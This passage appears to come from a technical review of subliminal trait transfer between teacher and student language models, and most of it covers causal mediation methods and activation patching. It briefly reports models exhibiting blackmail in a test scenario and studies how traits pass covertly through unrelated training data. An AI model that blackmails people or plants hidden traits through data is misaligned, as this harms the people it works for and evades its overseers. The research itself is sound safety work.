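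Divergence tokens, about 2% of the positions in the answers, accounted for part of the effect. Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between Granite's students from 23 to 10 points, and between Qwen's from 28 to 20. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce Granite's gap and barely changed Qwen's. Divergence tokens are not a reliable sign of subliminal learning, because they can also carry a trait between different base models through ordinary answers.

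### Changing only the judge's model

Kim and Choi's student writes its own lists and receives only scores from a judge, so they could change the judge's model without changing the source of the text. They kept the student, the animals and the training recipe the same, and replaced the usual judge with one made from the other small model or from an 8-billion-parameter Llama or Qwen model.

The trait was still present in the new judges' scores. With judges from the other model family, the favourite animal measurably affected the scores in 45 of the 46 cells. But it raised the scores of different lists. For a list $c$, let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the standardised scores from two judges with different favourite animals. Let $k(c)$ be how far the student's preference shifts when training makes that list more probable. The first training step then moves the paired students' preferences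 apart roughly in proportion to

$$\sum_c d(c)\,k(c).$$

This sum can be close to zero even when the judges disagree strongly, if they disagree about lists that don't move the student or if pushes in opposite directions cancel. Kim and Choi found that the correlation between $d(c)$ for a new judge and $d(c)$ for the student's own model as judge was never above 0.12, including for the larger judge from the student's own family.

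No combination with a new judge met the standard for established transfer. Across all 46 cells together, transfer was clearly weaker from the other family's judges than from the student's own model.

Invented words were a partial exception. Judges from every model shared a bias towards letters from the animal's name, whereas numbers had no such shared cue. In ten cells with Qwen students, transfer was larger where the new judge's scores were better aligned with the student (correlation 0.84). The same experiment can therefore contain both a signal that several models respond to and one that works only within a single model.

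### What a failed transfer leaves open

If a trait passes to a student that shares the teacher's base model but not to one with a different base model, the data probably don't contain the trait in a form that any model would learn. That makes subliminal learning more likely, but several other explanations remain.

A trait may transfer weakly because the teacher sends a weak signal or because the student is a poor learner. Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on a trait is separate from its ability to acquire one. Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. In Feng's comparison, the low rate in the Llama student may have as much to do with Llama as with the mismatch between teacher and student, because Llama models barely respond to the standard recipe even when the teacher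 is also a Llama.

Running all four pairings of two models can separate these explanations. Let $T_{ij}$ be the transfer from a teacher made from model $i$ to a student made from model $j$, measured against a control student. Suppose that it is the product of the teacher's strength $s_i$, the student's receptiveness $a_j$ and a factor $m_{ij}$ for how well the two models match. Then

$$\frac{T_{11}\,T_{22}}{T_{12}\,T_{21}}=\frac{m_{11}\,m_{22}}{m_{12}\,m_{21}},$$

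because the strengths and receptiveness cancel. A ratio well above 1 means that matching models gives an advantage of its own. The assumption of a product has some support. Across checkpoints saved during Pythia's pretraining, one factor for the teacher and one for the student, with a correction for how close the checkpoints were, explained about 95–98% of the variation in transfer. The ratio is only usable if all four transfers are clearly above zero, which may require more data or longer training.

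A student model can also be too weak to show a trait it has learned. Gemma's blackmail did not pass to the Qwen3.5-9B base model, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a blackmail rate of at most 3%. But the Llama model often produced gibberish in the scenario, so its low rate is weak evidence of what it had learned. Training the same model on explicit examples of the trait would show whether the test can detect the trait in that model at all.

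Answers from GPT-5.5 did much less than answers from the older GPT-4o to make students identify as GPT, probably because GPT-5.5 writes less like the ChatGPT text in the students' pretraining data. So even when a trait can pass through an ordinary association, a student may fail to acquire it because the teacher's style doesn't match the style the student learned to associate with that teacher.

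## Direct and indirect effects: what mediation analysis measures

Swapping the model, prompts or responses can show which part of a student's training gave it a trait, but not what changed inside the student. Mediation analysis examines the steps in between by dividing a treatment's effect into a part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that bypasses it.

Epidemiologists use mediation analysis for questions such as how quitting smoking prevents heart attacks. Quitting may also prevent high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, use this example to ask what fraction of the benefit does not depend on blood pressure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising the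 treatment alone can't answer such a question without special assumptions. Researchers would need to know how people who quit would have fared with the blood pressure they would have had as smokers, and nobody can observe that.

### The effects in symbols

In the cat experiment, let $t=1$ if the student trains on lists from a cat-loving teacher and $t=0$ if it trains on a neutral teacher's lists. The mediator is the student's activation along one direction in its residual stream when it reads a question about its favourite animal. This activation is $M_1$ in the cat-trained student and $M_0$ in the control student.

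$Y(t,m)$ is how often a student with training $t$ names the cat when its activation along that direction is $m$. So $Y(1,M_1)$ is the ordinary rate for the cat-trained student, and $Y(1,M_0)$ is its rate after an experimenter has set the activation back to the control student's value. With averages taken over questions and training runs, the effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect}&=Y(1,M_1)-Y(0,M_0),\\
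\text{controlled direct effect at }m&=Y(1,m)-Y(0,m),\\
\text{natural direct effect}&=Y(1,M_0)-Y(0,M_0),\\
\text{natural indirect effect}&=Y(0,M_1)-Y(0,M_0).
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect is the ordinary difference between the two students. The controlled direct effect is the difference between them when the activation is fixed at the same value $m$ in both, so it can vary with $m$. The natural direct effect is the difference that results from changing the training while keeping the activation at its control value. The natural indirect effect is the difference that results from giving the control student the activation that cat training would have produced.

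Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) introduced the term "natural" for the direct effect that Robins and Greenland had called "pure". It uses the example of a drug that causes headaches to show how natural and controlled direct effects differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. This patient would take no aspirin without the drug, so the natural direct effect is zero. But if a doctor gives aspirin in both conditions, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect is positive.

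The same distinction matters when experimenters add a steering vector to a model. If they choose its strength by hand, they may push the activation much further than training does. The result then shows what effect the direction can have, but not how much of the student's trait passes through it. To measure the natural indirect effect, they have to set the activation to the values it takes in the trained student.

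### A worked example

The rates in this table are invented:

| | Activation at control value $M_0$ | Activation at cat-trained value $M_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Control student | 5% | 30% |
| Cat-trained student | 15% | 45% |

The total effect is 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points. The natural direct effect is 15 − 5 = 10 points, and the natural indirect effect is 30 − 5 = 25. These add up to only 35. The other 5 points are an interaction, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes in the form

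$$Y(1,M_1)-Y(0,M_1)-Y(1,M_0)+Y(0,M_0)=45-30-15+5=5.$$

The interaction arises because the activation has a larger effect in the cat-trained student than in the control student. Raising it from $M_0$ to $M_1$ adds 25 points in the control student, while lowering it from $M_1$ to $M_0$ subtracts 30 points in the cat-trained student. The mediated share of the effect is therefore 25/40, or 62.5%, if the experimenter adds the activation to the control student, and 30/40, or 75%, if they remove it from the cat-trained student.

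Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment back to control. Here the natural direct effect is 10 and the reverse indirect effect is 15 − 45 = −30, so the total effect is 10 − (−30) = 40. Robins and Greenland's "total indirect effect" is the same 30 points with a positive sign.

Both shares are correct, but they have different uses. A researcher who wants to know whether the activation can produce the trait by itself needs the 25 points, while a developer who plans to suppress the trait by blocking the activation needs the 30 points.

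When the interaction is strong, the result can depend entirely on the choice of order. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither has any effect without the other, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works. The mediated share is 0% when measured by adding the activated protein to an untreated patient, but 100% when measured by removing it from a treated patient.

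Something similar could happen in a student if training both strengthens a direction and teaches later layers to turn it into the word "cat". Adding the direction to the control student would then do nothing, because its later layers never learned to respond to it.

The size and sign of the interaction also depend on the scale. In log-odds, the four invented rates give a total effect of 2.74, a direct effect of 1.21 and an indirect effect of 2.10. The direct and indirect effects now add up to more than the total, so the interaction is −0.56. The mediated share is 76% when the experimenter adds the activation and 56% when the experimenter removes it, whereas in percentage points the share is larger for removal.

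Stating the direct or indirect effect as a share of the total effect isn't useful when the two have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of clots, so the two effects could nearly cancel. Dividing either one by a total close to zero would give a huge, meaningless percentage, so it is better to report the effects themselves.

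### The chain from teacher to answer

In the cat experiment, the preference passes from teacher to student along a single chain:

$$\text{teacher}\rightarrow\text{text}\rightarrow\text{weights}\rightarrow\text{activations}\rightarrow\text{answer}.$$

The teacher's prompt changes the text the teacher writes. Training on this text changes the student's weights. The new weights change the activations the student computes for a question, which determine the probabilities of its answers.

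Because the student receives only the text, the text mediates all of the transfer, and the direct effect that bypasses it is zero. This follows from the set-up and does not need testing. The student's weights as a whole also mediate all of the transfer, as do all its activations taken together.

Mediation analysis becomes informative when the mediator is only part of one of these stages. In the text, it might be how often each number comes first in a list, or which tokens appear at the divergence positions. In the student, it might be one layer or one direction. The "direct" effect is direct only in the sense that it bypasses the chosen mediator, and it covers everything else that training changed, such as other directions or how later layers use the chosen one.

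Shares of an effect measured at different stages need not add up to 100%. The frequencies of first numbers could carry 80% of an effect and one direction in the student 75%, because the frequencies may act through the direction. To measure the effect that passes through both, an experimenter needs a path-specific effect, Pearl's term for the effect along a chosen route through several mediators. Pearl found that these effects generally need stricter conditions than ordinary direct and indirect effects.

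The text is the whole carrier only if nothing else passes between the models. A researcher who held the text fixed could still find an effect carried by the judge's scores in Kim and Choi's experiments, or by the teacher's probabilities in on-policy distillation. The carrier also includes which requests survive the filter.

A shared base model strengthens the link from text to weights. It is not a link in this chain, because the teacher's liking for cats does not change the student's starting weights.

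### Why measuring the mediator is not enough

Suppose researchers train many students and find that those with a higher activation along some direction name the cat more often. Something else could have caused both, such as a student happening to learn more from its data. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, call this a single-experiment design, because the researchers randomise only the treatment and then measure the mediator and the outcome. They show that when the mediator and outcome can each only be on or off, this design can't establish whether the indirect effect is positive or negative without further assumptions.

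The indirect effect can't be inferred from one experiment showing that training raises the activation and another showing that raising the activation makes the student name the cat, because both of these effects can be positive on average while the indirect effect is negative. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives a case where both average effects are +0.2 and the indirect effect is −0.2.

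These numbers can arise as follows. In 30% of cases, the treatment switches the mediator on, which switches the outcome off. In 10%, the treatment switches the mediator off, which switches the outcome on. In the remaining 60%, the treatment doesn't change the mediator, but switching the mediator on would switch the outcome on. The mediator's positive average effect comes entirely from the cases where the treatment doesn't change it. For student models, the cases could be different questions or different training runs.

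### Parallel and crossover designs

Imai and colleagues propose two designs for situations in which researchers can set the mediator themselves. In the parallel design, they randomly divide the subjects between two experiments. One randomises only the treatment and gives the total effect. The other randomises both the treatment and the mediator, which gives the controlled direct effect at each value of the mediator. Subtracting the average of these from the total gives

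$$\text{indirect effect}=\text{total effect}-\sum_m P(m)\left[Y(1,m)-Y(0,m)\right],$$

where $P(m)$ is the share of subjects in the second experiment whose mediator has the value $m$.

This formula is valid only if treatment and mediator do not interact in any individual subject. The invented rates violate that condition. If researchers set the activation to $M_0$ in half the students and $M_1$ in the other half, the direct effects are 10 and 15 points, respectively, and average 12.5. The formula then gives an indirect effect of 27.5 points, not the 25 or 30 found above.

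Imai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with research on the human brain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to change activity in a region at the front of the brain while people considered fair and unfair offers. In a mediation analysis, the treatment would be the fairness of the offer, the mediator would be the brain activity, and the outcome would be whether the player rejects the offer. But changing the brain activity affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones. The treatment and mediator therefore interacted, so the formula would not apply.

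The crossover design avoids this condition by using each subject twice. Researchers give a subject the treatment or the control, record the mediator and the outcome, then switch the subject to the other arm while holding the mediator at its recorded value. In the invented example, a student that begins in the control arm names the cat 5% of the time, then 15% after the switch. A student that begins with cat training goes from 45% to 30%. These are the four rates in the table, so the design recovers both indirect effects, 45 − 15 = 30 and 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points.

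With people, the main danger is that the first condition affects the response to the second. Imai and colleagues show how to avoid this in a study of racial discrimination in hiring. Researchers could send the real résumés of Black applicants to some employers unchanged, and to similar employers with only the name changed to one that sounds white. The qualifications stay at their natural values, and no employer sees the same résumé twice.

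Language models make the crossover much easier. An experimenter can train two students from the same base model with the same seed and the same order of requests, changing only the teacher's replies. The two files then serve as one subject in both conditions, and neither affects the other. To transplant the mediator, the experimenter asks both students the same question and replaces one component of the activation vector $h$:

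$$h'=h+(m-v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1; $v\cdot h$ is the student's own activation along it; and $m$ is the value recorded in the other student. The replacement changes the activation only along $v$. The design still needs assumptions, most importantly that the replacement affects the answer only by changing the intended variable.

### Mediation analysis enters language models

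In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this method to language models by studying gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from about 0.14 to 13.1.

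Vig and colleagues used parts of the network as mediators. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it had when the sentence said "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron at its "nurse" value. They could observe the same sentence under every combination of word and neuron value.

Changing about 4% of the neurons in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of changing all of them. In a related test with pronouns, 10 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between word positions, matched the effect of all the heads. The direct effect is zero by definition when the mediator is all of the neurons, as it is when the mediator is a student's complete activations.

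Their results also show why testing parts one at a time can mislead. On their scale of proportional change, the neurons' separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. A direction with a small indirect effect by itself may therefore still matter in combination with others. For the attention heads, however, the separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect.

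Vig and colleagues changed a word in the prompt and kept the weights fixed, so both conditions ran on the same network. In trait-transfer experiments, the treatment is training, so the two conditions have different weights. Moving an activation from one student to the other makes sense only if that activation's direction plays much the same role in both.

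## Which identification assumptions are plausible in neural networks

In the invented example, resetting one activation in the cat-trained student to the control student's value lowers its rate of naming the cat from 45% to 15%. The two students differ by 40 points in total, so it is tempting to conclude that 75% of the transferred preference passes through that activation. This conclusion depends on seven premises:

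1. Only the experimenter's choice decides which student trains on the cat-loving teacher's lists.
2. Nothing else affects both the activation and the answer.
3. It makes sense to combine the outcome of one kind of training with the activation from the other.
4. The network could produce the imposed activation in ordinary use.
5. Other parts of the network do not make up for the change.
6. Training examples and training runs are separate units.
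7. The chosen activation is the right variable.

Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Position* that interpretability papers rarely list such premises. They searched the main text of ten papers and found no section devoted to identification assumptions, though six papers discussed some of them. They report the same absence in a sample of 30 papers, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so this is weak evidence about the main text. Still, their distinction between validation and identification applies to the cat example, where the fall to 15% was measured and the 75% was inferred from it.

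An identification assumption may hold for a single forward pass, in which the weights are fixed, but fail for the training run that produced them.

### Assigning the treatment

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four conditions for identifying natural direct and indirect effects. Two of them together often go by the name sequential ignorability:

$$T\perp Y(t,m)\mid X,\qquad M\perp Y(t,m)\mid T,X.$$

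Here $T$ is the treatment, $M$ is the mediator, $X$ is a set of background variables, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". The first condition requires the treatment to be as good as random among units with the same background. The second requires the same of the mediator among units that also had the same treatment. The third rules out hidden common causes of treatment and mediator, and the fourth concerns outcomes from two different worlds.

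When an experimenter chooses the prompt for a forward pass or the lists for training, the conditions on the treatment hold by design, but careless handling can still break them. For example, if researchers rerun cat-trained students that fail to converge but keep control students that fail, the two groups differ in more than their teacher.

It is less clear that "a cat-loving teacher" is a single treatment. *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes a condition from the statistician Donald Rubin, the stable-unit-treatment-value assumption (SUTVA), which fails if a treatment has several unrecorded versions with different effects. An experimenter can prompt a trait in many wordings, and Kim and Choi's comparison of "love" with "have read about" showed that the wording matters. If $p(v)$ is the share of teachers given wording $v$, an experiment with several wordings estimates

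$$\sum_v p(v)\left[Y(v)-Y(\text{neutral})\right].$$

A result from only one prompt wording applies to that prompt and may not hold for the trait in general. Researchers can test this by writing a dozen prompts in advance, training students on each, and reporting how much the effect varies across prompts.

### Other causes of the activation and the answer

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) points out that causal analysis of a neural network has almost the opposite difficulties to causal analysis elsewhere. Researchers know every connection in the network and can read and change every variable, but the variables have no obvious meaning.

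Overwriting an activation removes ordinary confounding in a forward pass, because the activation's usual causes no longer determine its value. If the experimenter only records the activation, confounding is still possible. For example, a question about pets could raise both the activation and the probability of "cat", even if the activation had no effect on the answer.

The treatment's other effects can also be confounders. Someone who quits smoking may gain weight, which raises blood pressure and also strains the heart in other ways. Weight then confounds the relation between blood pressure and heart attacks, and randomising who quits doesn't remove this confounding, because quitting caused the weight gain. Similarly, cat training may change an early layer of the student that affects both the chosen activation and, by other routes through the residual stream, the answer.

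In a forward pass, the experimenter can measure $Y(1,M_0)$ despite the early layer, but the early layer limits what they can conclude from the mediated share. Any influence of the early layer that flows through the chosen activation counts as indirect, and the rest counts as direct. The mediated share could therefore be 75% even if training changed only the early layer.

When researchers can't set each unit's mediator to its own counterfactual value, they can estimate a different quantity. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) uses interventional effects, which depend only on the distribution of the mediator. One common form is

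$$\text{interventional indirect effect}=Y(1,G_1)-Y(1,G_0),$$

where $G_t$ is a random draw from the activations that students with training $t$ show. This quantity keeps its meaning even if nobody has measured the confounder, although estimating it from recorded data still takes further assumptions.

According to *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026), the no-confounding condition can hold for each of several mediators separately but fail for all of them together. For example, two directions in a student may depend on the same earlier layer. Overwriting both in one run is safer than measuring each one's share of the effect separately and adding the shares.

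The distinction between setting and recording a mediator also applies to training. Tang and colleagues set a mediator when they wrote synthetic lists that kept only a teacher's first-number frequencies. A researcher who correlates an activation with how often different students name the cat only records a mediator. The premise therefore holds by design when the experimenter sets the mediator, but must be assumed when the experimenter only records it. Setting the activation to randomly chosen values would show whether the correlation still holds.

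### Combining two worlds

The quantity $Y(1,M_0)$ mixes two worlds, because it takes the training from one and the activation from the other. For people, statisticians usually bridge the gap with an assumption called cross-world independence:

$$Y(t,m)\perp M(t').$$

It says that the outcome a person would have under treatment $t$ and mediator value $m$ is unrelated to the mediator value the same person would have under the other treatment $t'$. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) calls it impossible to verify, even in principle, without other equally problematic assumptions. If it does hold, two ordinary experiments are enough, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains. One experiment sets both treatment and mediator, the other sets only the treatment and records the mediator, and the researcher combines them:

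$$E[Y(t,M_{t'})]=\sum_m E[Y(t,m)]\,P(M_{t'}=m).$$

In Imai's example, two average effects are positive but the indirect effect is negative. Multiplying the two averages as if they were independent gives $0.2\times0.2=+0.04$ instead of the true −0.2, because the product doesn't account for which cases the treatment affected.

A forward pass needs no such assumption, because transplanting the control student's activation for the same question gives $Y(1,M_0)$ directly. But inserting the control student's average activation over all questions loses the link between each question and its activation, which brings back the problem in Imai's example.

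Forward passes are also not perfectly repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and studied how rounding errors change token probabilities. Rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that this order can cause significant variation between runs even with the same code and random seeds. An easy control is to save an activation and put it back into the same student on the same question. The answer shouldn't change, and any change measures numerical noise plus any bug in the intervention code.

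Training is harder to control. A fixed seed can give two students the same starting weights and the same order of requests, and with enough care the runs can match exactly. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes pretraining runs that were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one row in a batch of 256 received a different 194-token passage. Each run was deterministic after that, so the passage caused every later difference between them.

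The passage moved the weights a long way without taking the model to a very different solution. The distance between the final weights was 44.1% of the distance between runs with different seeds. But the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises on the way from one set of weights to the other, was only 3.0% of the barrier between those runs.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. Fine-tuning may be less sensitive because it starts from a trained model, but a cat-loving teacher changes thousands of replies rather than one passage. The difference between one cat-trained student and its twin therefore combines the effect of the trait with the accidental effects of training on different numbers. Fixing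 the seed makes the counterfactual well defined for that pair but doesn't remove the accidental effects.

An experimenter could also transfer a mediator during training by recording an activation at every step of the control run and imposing it at the same step of the cat run. Deterministic code makes this possible, but once the weights have diverged, step 500 in one run may no longer correspond to step 500 in the other. The experimenter can therefore construct each pair of training runs, but has to average over many pairs before attributing the difference to the trait. If replaying a run takes too much compute, *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) mentions two alternatives from earlier work, estimating effects that don't involve cross-world quantities or calculating bounds on the natural effects.

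### Activations the network never produces

Statisticians require that every combination of treatment and mediator they compare can occur. *Multiply Robust Causal Mediation Analysis with Continuous Treatments* (2021) states that the contrast otherwise can't be learned without extrapolation. In data on people, a missing combination shows up as an empty cell, but a neural network computes an output from any vector an experimenter inserts, so the output doesn't show whether the combination can occur.

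Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can produce a mediator that the network doesn't use. Their smallest example turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then an output:

$$h=(x,0,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

The first hidden value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third transmits information from the input to the output.

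Now suppose the network is processing $x=1$, and an experimenter copies in the value from $x'=5$ along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$, as if the input were 5. The patch does this by moving variation from the first unit, which has no influence on the output, into the second, which normally doesn't vary with the input. The direction therefore looks like a perfect mediator when judged only by the output.

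Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something over, and it has to predict "Mary" as the next word. To do so, it keeps track of which name came first. They used gradient descent to find a direction along which a patch would switch this information. They then measured the percentage by which the patch reduces the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. Above 100%, the log-odds favor the wrong name on average.

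| What they patched | One MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without the part the next weight matrix ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

An MLP layer processes each token position separately. In this layer, replacing a single direction had a large effect, although replacing the whole layer had almost none. Removing the ignored part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal.

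In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as ordinary facts about a network's geometry. They argue that the test also rejects good directions. The third unit in the small network carries the signal, yet when they apply the test to it, the output after the patch drops from 5 to 1.8.

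That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, makes the output 5 again. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because a network with one output responds to only one direction. The small network therefore can't show whether the test is reliable. Wu and colleagues are more convincing when they argue generally that activations naturally vary in ways later layers ignore, so a genuine direction may contain an ignored part.

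Wu and colleagues also object to the measure Makelov and colleagues used. The patch in the MLP layer changed which name GPT-2 predicted in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components share the signal, so one that shifts half of the log-odds matters even if it can't change the answer alone. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction using one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which Wu and colleagues rightly call overfitting.

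Part of the dispute is about the experiment's purpose. A direction that switches the answer is useful for controlling a model whether or not the model normally uses it. But a mediated share is meant to describe what the student normally does, so the objection of Makelov and colleagues matters for trait transfer.

Interventions often produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular methods, and all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution. Even mixing two natural activations can do this. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, $1.41r$ from its centre. The crossover design has the same risk, because a control student's value along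 one direction may never occur together with the cat-trained student's values along the others.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. They reduced the departures by adding a penalty for them when training the intervention, though they present this only as a first step. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures the distance of a patched activation $a$ from natural ones with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

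$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

By default it flags a patch whose distance is above 2, and treats the patch as pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. An ordinary draw from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian lies about $\sqrt d$ from the mean, so the distance threshold should come from unpatched activations. Effect size can't show that a patch is spurious, because a real mediator also has a large effect.

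A similar problem arises in training, where blocking one direction at every step may produce a student unlike any that the normal recipe produces. Comparing its loss on ordinary text with that of normally trained students would reveal severe damage. Experimenters can test the premise in both settings, though passing the tests doesn't prove it. For a forward pass, the most useful checks are measuring the distance from natural activations and comparing the results with those from patching the whole layer.

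### Parts that compensate

Removing a component may have little effect because other components compensate for its absence. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. It was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have made the model robust to damage. For 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how the later layers changed.

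After the removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally suppress the most probable token, also suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit, the score from which a model computes a token's probability. If a cat direction normally added 3 units to the logit of "cat" and other parts restored 70% of any loss, removing the direction would lower the logit by only 0.9.

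Researchers disagree about what causes this self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. According to them, some components always push against the signal, and removing the signal also removes their reason to push. They tested this in four models that judged statements as true or false, by changing the signal in one or two key neurons gradually. At dose $\lambda=1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent and at −1 it is reversed. A later component's contribution to the answer should then follow a straight line:

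$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions may not apply to a whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two held-out doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range, but the responses levelled off beyond full reversal.

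*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair in GPT-2 XL into a release of suppression, a backup response from other components and a small correction for normalisation. When ten attention heads were removed, the backup response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits restored. When twenty or more were removed, it was at least twice as large as the release of suppression. These results don't necessarily contradict Ahmad and colleagues, because a backup component could also respond linearly.

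Mediation estimates mean different things depending on whether compensation is always present or occurs only after damage. If it is always part of the network, it belongs to the natural indirect effect, and the 0.9 correctly measures what changing the activation does, though not how much the direction contributes before other parts compensate. A developer who wants to suppress the trait needs the 0.9, and a researcher describing how the intact student produces its answer also needs the 3. If a backup mechanism responds only to damage, the 0.9 partly reflects the intervention.

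For a forward pass, researchers can therefore test the premise, and it will often fail. They can move the activation from the cat-trained value towards the control value in small steps,

$$a(k)=M_1+k(M_0-M_1),\qquad 0\le k\le1,$$

while recording how later layers respond. A straight line suggests standing opposition, and a sudden bend suggests a mechanism that switches on.

Compensation can be much stronger during training, since gradient descent can build a new route if the usual one is blocked. If a student learns to prefer cats even with a direction blocked from the start, ordinary students may still use that direction. Comparing a student with the direction blocked throughout training to one with it blocked only afterwards would separate what ordinary training uses from what training could do instead.

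### What counts as a separate unit

SUTVA also requires that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. Questions put to a model with fixed weights meet this condition by design if each starts with an empty context. Agents that read each other's messages violate it, so the independent unit in Vaid's experiments with live teams is the team.

Training examples completely violate the assumption of no interference. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes training as a complete interference graph, in which every example can affect the outcome for every other, because one model learns from all of them. The effect of a number list on a student therefore depends on the other lists. Google DeepMind's date prompts are a practical example, since deleting Gemini's responses to them had no effect while its other responses remained.

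*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* instead proposes assuming uniform training stability, a property of the training algorithm that limits how much the loss on any training example can change in the worst case. Models that fit their training data almost perfectly come close to satisfying this assumption. But it helps little with trait transfer, where the outcome is an answer about animals and the training examples are lists of numbers.

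The effects of training examples can be predicted even when the examples interfere with one another. *Datamodels* (2022) gives each training example a weight and uses the weights to predict how a model will behave after training on a subset of the examples. In a stress test, the researchers removed between 20 and 2,560 examples that had zero weight and retrained. The predictions became somewhat less accurate but remained good. Adding up the effects of separate examples can be a useful approximation, but researchers should check it by retraining without whole groups of examples.

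Causal claims about training are safest when the unit of analysis is the training run. If a student names the cat in 40% of 5,000 answers, the standard error of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points, but this applies only to that student, and another seed could give a very different rate. Runs are separate units by design if each has its own seed and its own sample of the teacher's lists. If all the students share one sample, their average describes results for that sample, and generating new lists from the same teacher would show whether the result holds more widely.

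### Whether the variable is the right one

The discussion so far has assumed that we already know which variable is the mediator. In medicine, blood pressure is an obvious choice. But a student model has thousands of activations for each token, and an experimenter has to decide which direction in activation space, if any, represents a liking for cats.

Causal abstraction is a formal way to justify such a choice. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, for example one that stores a favourite animal and then names it. The researcher also specifies a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. In practice, researchers copy activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and count how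 often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Many algorithms and maps may pass this test.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different subnetworks that did the task perfectly by themselves, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and found that both fitted the network, with 159 perfect ways to locate them in it.

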